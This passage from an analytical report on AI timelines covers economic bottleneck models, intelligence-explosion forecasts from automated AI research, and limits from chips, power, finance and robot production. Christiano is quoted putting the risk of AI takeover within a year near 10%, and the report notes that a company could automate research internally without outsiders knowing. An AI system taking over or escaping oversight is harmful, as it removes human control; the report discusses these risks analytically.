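The law also assumes a fixed list of tasks, so it sometimes underestimates the speedup. Researchers who can run a million simulations may need fewer slow laboratory tests, which shrinks the slow part of the work. But automation can also reveal delays that nobody had noticed, such as the time a manager takes to read the results.

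### Weak links in the economy

Economists apply the same reasoning to whole countries. Charles Jones of Stanford calls the tasks that hold back production "weak links". Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises his case. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electrification, antibiotics, computers and the internet arrived. A desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner's productivity has risen far less. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones writes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

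Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn this into a model. They treat output as the product of many tasks, all of them essential. The key number is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At 1 or above, making a single task infinitely productive would make output infinite. Below 1, the other tasks limit the gain. If AI performs tasks that account for a share s of the economy with infinite productivity, and nothing else changes, then

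new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

When σ is 1/2, the exponent is 1 and the formula gives the same ceiling as Amdahl's law. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so free and unlimited software would raise output by about 2%. Jones and Tonetti prefer a lower σ of 0.3. With that value, if cognitive labour accounts for a third of the economy, as they suppose, automating all of it with infinite productivity raises output by about 19%. Conversable Economist reports the same figure from Jones's essay.

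This figure depends heavily on σ, whose value nobody knows for an economy with such AI in it. With σ at 3/4, output more than triples. The calculation leaves all the displaced office workers idle. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and doubled the labour available there, the same model would give a gain of nearly 50%. The calculation also covers only one round of automation and leaves out the inventions that unlimited cognitive labour would produce.

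Jones and Tonetti add inventions in a second model, in which higher output pays for more research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks. They run it with two sets of assumptions:

- If AI continues the historical pattern for American business, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at constant growth.
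- If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income goes to infinity before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

Even the second case stays far below the 30% threshold for transformation in 2030. But the model does not show that growth will always stay gradual. Jones and Tonetti find that growth explodes when the last weak links disappear. In their business-as-usual case, they compare a future in which AI eventually automates everything with one in which a few tasks always need people. Growth in the two futures is indistinguishable for 75 years, so steady growth today is poor evidence about whether an explosion will come later.

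The result is also sensitive to its inputs. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback from output to research and back in one number. Growth explodes if that number is above 1 and settles at a constant rate if it is below 1. Their value is 0.95 for business as usual and 2.06 for the computer industry, so a small error in the first could change the long-run outcome. One input is the share of tasks that machines have taken over since 1950, which they estimated by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a measurement they call "heroic". When they halve the automation rate the tool gave them, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines have improved than workers drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

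Dominic Coey's main complaint in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) is that little in the model is specific to AI. He points out that research in the model improves all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas companies would have a strong incentive to aim their research at the bottlenecks. The model also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and it treats labour as growing only with the population, although investment could produce digital workers much faster. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is far easier than building a model with them. Each of his three extensions would probably speed up growth, but we can't tell from his list by how much.

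*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), on the blog Bayesian Investor, makes the more basic argument that the elasticity matters so much because human labour, which improves slowly, performs the remaining tasks. If robots could do general physical work as well as a typical person, growth would be limited by things like energy instead of human slowness. The post forecasts such robots around the end of the decade and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The logic is sound, but the date for the robots is speculative because it extends AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks to physical ones, where the evidence is thinner.

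Some limits would survive even full automation. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) considers scarce factors that nobody can reproduce, such as land, which can restrict growth after AI has replaced workers. Weak links do not slow everything down, however, because an attacker needs to damage only one. Jones warns that they may bring dangers forward, because an AI that is superhuman only at programming could help someone break into the financial system or a virology laboratory.

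### Thorstad's case against the singularity

The philosopher David Thorstad challenges the fast view in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). The hypothesis is that self-improving AI will improve at an accelerating rate for a sustained period and become far more intelligent than people. Thorstad thinks such an unusual claim needs very strong evidence, and that its best-known defenders, including the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Chalmers, have not supplied it.

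Thorstad gives several reasons for doubt. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A process that speeds up in most respects is still limited by its slowest part. Chips and energy run into physical limits. He also observes that computing power has grown exponentially while performance at tasks such as chess and weather forecasting has improved roughly linearly, so intelligence need not accelerate even if the inputs to it do.

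The point about ideas has good historical support. Astral Codex Ten mentions research finding that science needs exponentially more researchers to keep making discoveries at a constant rate. But those researchers were not getting smarter, whereas an AI that improves itself brings more ability to each harder problem. Whether its growing ability outweighs the growing difficulty depends on the returns to research effort, which we can't determine from the history of human science alone.

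The argument from linear gains depends on the units. Chess ratings are built so that each gain of 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten. If a program's rating rises linearly, its odds of beating a fixed opponent therefore grow exponentially. Whether linear gains on some measure of intelligence would have gradual effects depends on what it measures, which is again Yudkowsky's point about smooth graphs.

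Thorstad also argues against a stronger claim than the one gradualists need to refute, namely that AI will keep accelerating until it is vastly more intelligent than people. If automated research made ten years of technological progress in one year and then reached the limits he describes, his conclusion would still hold even though progress had been abrupt.

### How long a gradual rise takes

All these arguments concern the size of the steps between one system and the next, and they don't establish how quickly those steps will come. If ten successive improvements each double the pace of AI research, they take ten years at one a year and 20 months at one every two months. Christiano's argument is equally compatible with both.

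Davidson forecast a rise that is continuous but short. As Astral Codex Ten reports, he estimated in 2023 that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human work to being able to do all of it, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. Along the way, each system is only slightly better than the one before, and people do the work it can't yet do. To show that the rise will take decades, a gradualist would need evidence that particular tasks will keep needing people, or something equally slow, for that long.

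## The case for short timelines and a rapid takeoff

People who expect transformation soon can accept most of what sceptics say about hospitals, factories and offices, because they think AI needs to master only AI research first. If AI companies automate their own research in the next year or two, they could have systems better than any human expert while most employers are still working out how to use today's models. Those systems would then transform everything else.

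### Why AI research may come first

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies may well automate AI research and development (R&D) before most other work. Almost all AI R&D happens on computers, and researchers can often measure success, for example by whether a model trains faster. The first company to automate it would gain a large advantage over its competitors. AI companies also understand their own work better than anyone else's, and have far more data about it.

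AI companies can get feedback from real use without the years of waiting that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, because they use their own models. A company can give a new model to its researchers as soon as training ends, and often see within hours whether the code it writes works. Nobody outside the company has to buy the model, insure it or reorganise around it first.

A company could automate much of its research without outsiders knowing and without any visible effect on the economy. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use their newest systems internally first, and that current reporting rules either don't properly cover internal research or don't specify what companies must report.

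Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, a single leading company's existing compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. This would start a feedback loop, in which the AI researchers develop better and cheaper successors and so enlarge the workforce again without new chips. At the current pace of efficiency improvements, the automated workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

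Chan and colleagues call the possible result an intelligence explosion, in which AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less. A larger workforce doesn't guarantee one. If a company went from 5,000 researchers to 5 million, each would have a thousandth as much compute for experiments, and many would duplicate one another's work. But progress could be abrupt even if it sped up by far less than a thousandfold.

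### From the data centre to the rest of the world

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) that only does AI research would not change the work of a nurse or a farmer. The argument therefore depends on a second stage, in which automated researchers build systems that are good at everything else. These systems would design robots, medicines and materials, and do whole jobs instead of parts of them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, says that AI able to accelerate research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years.

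If this is right, the delays in adopting today's AI are a poor guide to how long adoption would take with more capable systems. In the earlier worked example, employers took three years to reorganise because they were fitting a new tool around people. They might need much less time to adopt a system that could do a whole job as well as an expert and advise them on how to reorganise. An AI company could also start businesses of its own instead of waiting for customers to change theirs.

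The step from automating AI research to automating other work is the least certain part of the argument. Models have improved quickly at coding and mathematics because they can make millions of attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. Chan and colleagues concede that fields such as biology might need slower and more expensive feedback from the real world. Automated researchers might therefore be very good at training models but still produce models that run a hospital badly.

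Paul Christiano disagrees, arguing in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that people would have little chance of competing with. One possible reason is that learning a job from a few examples is itself a research problem that automated researchers could work on. A system that learned as efficiently as a person wouldn't need millions of attempts to learn to run a hospital. Nobody has built such a system yet, so this remains a plausible prediction.

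### Possible, on mixed evidence

The people who signed the paper by Chan and colleagues include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, three of the most eminent researchers in the field, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The economist Anton Korinek, whose work on scarce factors supports part of the gradualist case, also signed it.

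Their claim is more cautious than the list of names might suggest. They think an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for one urgently, but they call the evidence "preliminary and sometimes mixed". They consider several things that could slow the feedback loop:

- **Harder ideas:** The historical data suggest that growth in the automated workforce would outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The data are limited, and the models simplify a great deal.
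- **Compute for experiments:** The evidence is mixed, because nobody knows whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models.
- **Training data:** The supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even today's pace of progress after 2028. Models can generate their own practice material in some fields but perhaps not in others.
- **Tasks that resist automation:** Theoretical work suggests that fast enough automation could overcome them, but nobody has data on which tasks they will be.
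- **Slow processes:** Training a leading model can take three months or more, and there is no direct evidence on how much this would hold back progress.

Chan and colleagues conclude that automation has not yet raised research productivity enough to start an explosion, though the newest systems are probably getting close. They also mention tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028. Today's best systems still have odd gaps in ability. For example, GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at OpenAI can finish in hours or days.

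This position is enough to reject the claim that transformation by 2030 is out of the question, but it isn't a forecast and gives no probability. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulatory compliance take time. Staff at AI companies have an interest in making their products sound powerful, but this paper asks governments to consider tighter oversight of those companies, so self-promotion is probably not the main motive.

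### The forecast of 10 November 2026

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project all think that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 at 35–65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Together they imply a rapid takeoff, since they leave only months between an AI that can take over AI research and one that outperforms experts in nearly every field.

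The biggest reason for the forecast was a report on Anthropic by the evaluation group METR. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI is making the company's research progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. This is a larger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because research also depends on compute. If progress rose with the square root of labour, for instance, a company would need nearly three times as much labour to make progress 1.7 times as fast.

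They estimate the date of a SAR in six ways.

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much AI boosts researchers' output, by their own account | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the rise in automation at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up for each point of benchmark progress | July or December 2027 |
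| Davidson's simple model of a software explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

The first method assumes that AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent pace, which is a cautious assumption if automation is speeding up progress. The method's weak point is the level of taste it assumes AI has now. The filtered model in the last row usually starts from a higher level, which in its middle case equals that of a median researcher. Lifland and colleagues attribute that model's earlier date to this higher starting level and to its allowance for further automation.

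The labour method relies on researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them, which may be too optimistic. If they always reported twice the true effect, an exponential trend would reach its target just one doubling later than predicted. The error would be worse if their exaggeration grew over time, perhaps with their enthusiasm for AI, because the estimated trend would then be too steep. Lifland and colleagues think an exponential may be too conservative in other respects.

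For the automation method, one measure of pace is the share of Anthropic's R&D work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. A straight line through these two points reaches 100% in about November 2027. But the last quarter of the work will probably be harder to automate than the first. Even at 100%, people would still be supervising, and deciding what to work on may be the hardest part of the job to automate.

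The benchmark method uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many test results into one score. Each new point on the index seems to have added more to research speed than the one before, and the method assumes that this trend will continue. It gives December 2027 if researchers' accounts are accurate, and July 2027 if there was no meaningful automation a year ago and the whole speed-up has come since. Changing an assumption about a single year moves the date by five months, which shows how little data the method has.

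Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year, so a SAR would have to arrive in 2027. However, the model assumes that software improvements alone can sustain an explosion, which many sceptics dispute, so it can help estimate when an explosion would happen but isn't evidence that one will.

The filtered model gives the earliest date and is the hardest to interpret. The AI Futures Model runs many simulations with different assumptions, and Lifland and colleagues kept only those that matched the 1.7 speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. The February date therefore comes from a small and unusual group of simulations. The date moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May. They looked for reasons the model had been so wrong but reached no strong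 conclusions.

These six results are not all independent, because several depend on data about one company and an error in the 1.7 figure would affect more than one of them. At least three also leave out any further speed-up from automation, so they could be too late as well as too early. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

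### How much the shape of the curve matters

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters are moving in the right direction but disagrees about 2027. He puts the chance of a SAR that year below 50%, though not far below. He would be surprised but not shocked if there were no deliberate slowdown and still nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028. He also worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of one possibility.

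His reason is that past data are noisy and small changes in the rate of acceleration can move the date a long way. To show how large the effect can be, the table starts with two figures that Lifland and colleagues use, a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. It extends them in three ways to find when AI research would run ten times as fast as it did before AI helped.

| Assumption about the speed-up | Date it reaches tenfold |
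|---|---|
| It rises by 0.5 every six months | Early 2035 |
| It rises by the same percentage every six months | Mid-2029 |
| The part above normal speed, which went from 0.2 to 0.7, keeps growing 3.5-fold every six months | November 2027 |

Two data points aren't enough to determine which of these is right. Those who believe in a strong feedback loop will prefer the last row, and those who expect bottlenecks will prefer the first. Two of the three dates fall well before the end of 2030, so this evidence is a serious problem for anyone who rules out an intelligence explosion by then, though it supports any particular year much less strongly.

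### What Christiano changed his mind about

Christiano told Patel that without any slowdown, there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. He was speaking for himself, although he had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto the same month. In the first, he said there was a high risk of a takeover within three years, with much of that risk after the first year. In the second, he said there was no evidence that AI progress would slow in the next four years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He thought it reasonably likely that progress would continue for another ten years.

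Two recent developments influenced his view, the METR report and AI's performance on research problems in mathematics and computer science. He argued in the second lecture that AI had brought more advances in mathematics during October than in the previous decade, and asked what would follow if the same were true of machine learning. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier and depends more on compute, but it also gets more money and attention.

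The comparison with mathematics shows that AI can produce original research in a difficult field, and that a field can change within months. But a computer can check a proof cheaply, while testing whether a new training method works on the largest models may take weeks on expensive chips. Machine learning research could therefore speed up a lot, but still less than mathematics did.

Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes Christiano as saying that the most obvious way he has been wrong is that "things have moved way faster than I anticipated", and that this was already true a year ago. Mowshowitz adds that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano now describes is remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016.

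He no longer expects a slow takeoff, but his reasoning still fits the continuous one he argued for in 2018. He expects AI to do more and more of the research, quickly increasing the quantity and quality of research labour. He doesn't predict that somebody will stumble on a secret method that makes AI vastly more capable overnight. By his account, the pace of AI progress has already roughly doubled in 6 to 12 months, even with diminishing returns and limits on compute. If it doubled several more times, the industry could make ten years of progress in one, although each system might be only modestly better than the last.

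However, his 2018 view that AI would bring rapid economic growth before superintelligence is now in doubt, because world growth is still far below the levels he had in mind. Patel asked him why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled. One explanation, based on the argument about internal use, is that a company's own research can benefit from a new system well before its customers do.

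His old test for a slow takeoff, a four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling, could now give either result. Suppose superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027. If output doubles between then and the end of 2031, and doubles again in 2032, the takeoff is slow by his test. If output first doubles during 2029, it is fast. Yet AI systems might have improved identically in both cases, with the results differing only because factories and laboratories responded at different speeds. *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* calls "fast" and "slow" takeoff very unclear concepts, and this example supports that claim.

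### Sceptics who have moved

Patel has changed his view too. For a year and a half he had argued that current models are less useful at work because they learn poorly. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still says it is "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, but he expects superintelligence by 2030 because AI will improve itself. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* quotes him as predicting AI "at least as good as the best human experts in every field" by then. Such AI is closer to TED-AI than to superintelligence as defined here, but its arrival by 2030 would still contradict most of the case for long timelines.

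Erdil's change of view matters more, because his argument for multi-decade timelines is one of the sceptics' most detailed. In a late November debate with Kokotajlo, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. In April 2025, Erdil had given only about a 10% chance of a tenfold acceleration in algorithmic progress at any time in the next ten years.

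Erdil's median for full automation is still 2040. For 2027, he expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed, whereas Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. But the two agreed that the gap between their probabilities was not huge, and that society needs a plan even if the chance is only 20%.

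## Can chips, power and data centres be built in time?

An AI company can copy a trained model in minutes, but it needs chips to run the copies. The most concrete argument against transformative AI within four years is that nobody can build enough chip factories, data centres and power stations by the end of 2030, however capable AI becomes.

### The supply chain and its lead times

One factory etches an AI chip's processor onto a silicon wafer, and another makes the high-bandwidth memory that supplies it with data. Advanced packaging then joins the two. These steps don't take long when the factories have spare capacity. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers make the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and package it about 8 weeks before.

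The long delays come from adding capacity. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated lead times for investments of different sizes.

| What a company has to do | Size of investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
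| Upgrade a chip factory substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to lead times. This also slows investment, because investors who want to see the returns on one project before paying for a bigger one have to wait longer. At the growth rate of the time, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030. Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until about 2035.

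A chip factory approved in December 2026 would open between the end of 2030 and the end of 2031, too late for the four-year window. Everything else in the table fits within the window, so the argument depends on whether transformative AI needs new chip factories.

Making more AI chips may not require new processor factories. In 2025, the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, but only about 12% of its most advanced processors. By outbidding the makers of phones and laptops, they could in principle get about eight times as many processors from existing factories. Packaging grew from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later, but memory is harder to expand.

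### What companies built in 2026

The slowest data centre project among Epoch AI's examples in 2025 was Meta's Hyperion, a site of more than 1.5 gigawatts that was due in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after the project began. Epoch AI later updated its timeline and expects Hyperion to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, about three years after its records for the site begin. (The H100 was Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023 and is now a common unit of computing power.) This is still a projection, and Epoch AI expected no chips to be running there before December 2026.

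Working sites are better evidence. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the New Carlisle site, which Amazon built for Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts in November, SpaceX's Colossus 2 at about 946 and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at about 824. A year earlier, Epoch AI had found that such sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt, though some of the dates it used were still forecasts. It expected Abilene to reach a gigawatt in July 2026. Abilene was probably a little late, though the gigawatt includes power for cooling and the 824 megawatts do not.

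Epoch AI measures these build times from when crews clear the land, so they leave out the time spent earlier on finding a site, getting permits and arranging a power supply. Even so, two to three years looks about right for the largest data centres, and four to five looks too pessimistic. A company could break ground on a gigawatt site in late 2028 and plausibly have it running by the end of 2030.

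There is less direct evidence on upgrades to chip factories. But the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That would have been hard to achieve if upgrades took much longer than two years. Companies have already started work on much of the next wave of data centres. Hyperion and two other sites due between October 2027 and January 2028 would together have the computing power of 9.2 million H100s, nearly half that of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

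Epoch AI produces most of the public figures on AI hardware, so a mistake in its methods could affect several of these estimates.

### Memory, power and money

Demand for compute is growing faster than supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated in May that the world's capacity to run AI models was growing 3.4-fold a year, while use was growing about tenfold. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that paying Anthropic customers were running into usage limits and outages. The writer Benjamin Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of compute, which normally falls by about 30% a year, had risen by 30% in four months.

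Memory may be the tightest constraint. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of available memory capacity (Android Authority, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, December 2026). IDC expects phone and PC shipments to each fall by about 14% this year. If AI already takes half the capacity, taking the rest would only double its supply. Further growth would have to come from new or upgraded memory factories, or from models that need less memory.

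Power supply affects where companies can build data centres more than whether they can build them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that 30 gigawatts for AI would take about 25% of Japan's generating capacity, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's, but that the United States and China could supply it more easily. Connecting to the grid can still be slow. Ambition Capital's *The Race for the Warm Shell*, an investment newsletter and not a strong source, puts the wait at four to seven years in many of the main AI markets, up from two or three in 2024. A site that joined the queue today might therefore not be connected within four years. Developers can avoid some of the wait by buying sites that already have a connection, or by building where natural gas is plentiful. They can also pay to speed up a project, as QTS did when it spent $55.1 million to bring one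 forward by four months.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). They spent about $410 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the four companies and Oracle were on course to spend more on construction and equipment in the third quarter than their businesses brought in. Further growth in spending therefore depends increasingly on borrowing.

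Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for a project that Anthropic announced when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. Investors lent $34.5 billion to a company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which profits from sales of these chips, promised to cover most of the losses if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charged 5.75% interest on the largest portion of the Broadcom-backed debt and 8.5% on the portion without Broadcom's backing. Google similarly backed the loans for five data centres.

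The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one area is becoming more likely to spread, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026). If Anthropic failed, for example, its deal would leave Broadcom and Google owing money to Anthropic's lenders at the same time as they lost a major customer. Finance is not holding construction back at present, but it could suddenly become scarce. A crash in 2027 or 2028 would be a stronger argument against transformative AI within four years than the time it ordinarily takes to build a data centre.

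### How far training compute could grow by the end of 2030

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Four more years at that rate would multiply it by 625 (5 × 5 × 5 × 5), which is equivalent to 2.8 tenfold increases. The table compares this with two slower rates.

| Assumption for December 2026 to December 2030 | Growth per year | Total growth | Tenfold increases |
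|---|---|---|---|
| The trend since 2020 continues | 5× | 625× | 2.8 |
| Training compute grows as fast as chip sales have since 2024 | 2.5× | 39× | 1.6 |
| Companies stop increasing their spending on chips | About 1.6× | 6× | 0.8 |

For comparison, about four tenfold increases separated GPT-2, which wrote rudimentary text in 2019, from GPT-4 in 2023.

In the last row, compute keeps growing even though spending doesn't. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That stock had tripled in a year, so buyers had added about 13 million. If sales grew 2.5-fold in 2026, buyers added another 33 million, for a total of 53 million. If spending then stays flat while computing power per dollar grows 30% a year, as in the past, buyers will add about 265 million more by the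 end of 2030. The stock would then be six times its size at the end of 2026, ignoring chips that wear out. Training compute would also grow sixfold if its share of the total stayed the same.

The first row, which has the fastest growth, is unlikely. Leading companies have expanded so fast partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the total and their compute kept growing that much faster than the world's, they would have around 80% within five years. After that, they could grow little faster than the industry as a whole. Continued fourfold growth would require the industry to more than double its spending every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would spend over $8 trillion in 2030, or about 7% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this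 would be feasible only if AI were already dramatically accelerating economic growth, so growth this fast would nearly require the transformation it is supposed to help cause.

An older forecast supports the middle row. Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. The largest run with a public estimate, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. If the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year since then, they now use about 5 × 10^27, which leaves room for a further 40-fold increase.

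Such a slowdown would probably slow AI progress too, since companies would have less compute for training and experiments. But they could still improve their methods, and Epoch AI itself sees no reason to expect a "wall".

### How many AI workers could today's chips run?

Hardware limits rule out transformation by the end of 2030 only if transformation needs much more compute than companies have already installed or ordered. One test is to estimate how many AI workers the existing chips could support.

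Chan and colleagues reach their figure of millions of researchers by dividing the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a company's models can produce in a day by the number they need for a day of research. OpenAI's compute for running models can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. This gives 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, so their range runs from 2 million to 200 million.

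The calculation assumes today's running costs and uses all the capacity that now serves OpenAI's customers. The tests were also self-contained tasks, whereas real projects probably involve more reading and failed attempts. But even if each day of expert work took 100 times as many tokens as Chan and colleagues assume, OpenAI could still run the equivalent of 200,000 researchers, and it has at most a few thousand now.

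Their method follows an October 2025 estimate by Epoch AI, which put OpenAI's capacity at about 7 million workers on the tasks that AI could already do. That figure is uncertain partly because there are different ways to measure a day's work. A person thinks at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, and using that measure would give 80 million workers. Using the number of tokens GPT-5 spent on software tasks gave an estimate between 2.4 million and 24 million.

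Estimates for the whole world differ just as widely. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, estimates only 6.8 million AI workers. It assumes that each worker needs nearly 3 million tokens a day, and one of its methods counts the workers that AI companies' current revenue would pay for, which depends on demand as well as on the supply of chips. Todd estimates about 100 million workers with the abilities of GPT-5. A summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives 33 to 171 million agents running at once on the memory shipped through 2027, or billions if they use efficient open models.

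| Estimate | Compute included | AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | OpenAI's | 7 million (range 400,000 to 300 million) |
| Chan and colleagues | OpenAI's | 2 million to 200 million |
| 01.me | The world's, early 2026 | 6.8 million |
| Todd | The world's, spring 2026 | About 100 million |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Chips with memory shipped through 2027 | 33 to 171 million at once |

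The number of tokens a chip can produce also depends heavily on the length of the input. *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that Nvidia's newest chips at the end of 2025 could together produce 20 billion tokens a second for short requests, but only 500 million when each request included 128,000 tokens of background. Research is more like the second case. The lower output would still support about 86 million researchers at 500,000 tokens a day each. However, this figure is for an open model, which may need less compute than the best private ones.

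Erdil's comparison with human brains sets a much stricter standard. One H100 has about the computing power that he attributes to one brain, so the chips sold by the end of 2026 match about 53 million brains. If spending stays flat, that would rise to about 320 million by the end of 2030. Because chips can work day and night, an H100 could do the work of about four people with 40-hour weeks. The 2030 total could then do the work of about 1.3 billion people, which would be a large addition to the world's workforce of more than 3 billion but not enough to replace most of it.

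If transformation means AI taking over most jobs directly, hardware is a serious obstacle, at least while AI needs as much computing power as a brain. But if AI first automates AI research, a single company already has enough chips to run far more AI researchers than it has human ones. AI 2027 relies on this second route. Its *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed on 6% of its compute.

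Better software would relax the limit further. The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, partly because of cheaper hardware. At that rate, an AI researcher that was 100 times too expensive at first would become affordable in less than two years. But Epoch AI measured the fall on tests of maths, science and games, and costs may fall more slowly for long research projects.

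So the shortage of chips makes transformation by the end of 2030 less likely, but it could still happen if automated researchers made much better use of the chips they had.

### Robots and the factories that make them

The hardware limit is strongest for physical work, because better software cannot substitute for robot bodies. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, but most of the robots were for research and marketing, since few could do useful work.

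Denain and Rivière then imagine that robots become able to do most manual work and that demand soars at the end of 2027. Manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories. In China a factory can be ready in as little as six to nine months, while a new one in the West usually takes two years or more. Converting a car plant can take six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

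The scarcest components in humanoid robots are precision reducers, the gears that convert a motor's speed into enough force to move a limb. If robot makers bought the world's entire current output, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year. Reducers are much easier to make than chips, and Denain and Rivière think very strong demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold.

They conclude that manufacturers could clearly reach a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Wartime experience suggests 10 to 30 million, but starting an industry almost from nothing can be slow even in wartime. The United States needed four years to build up synthetic rubber production during the Second World War, despite enormous government funding.

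Billions of people do physical work. Even 10 million humanoids working around the clock would replace only about 40 million of those workers, and most of the robots would be built in the last year of the window. Simpler machines could add more. Manufacturers already make about 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots a year, though most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners.

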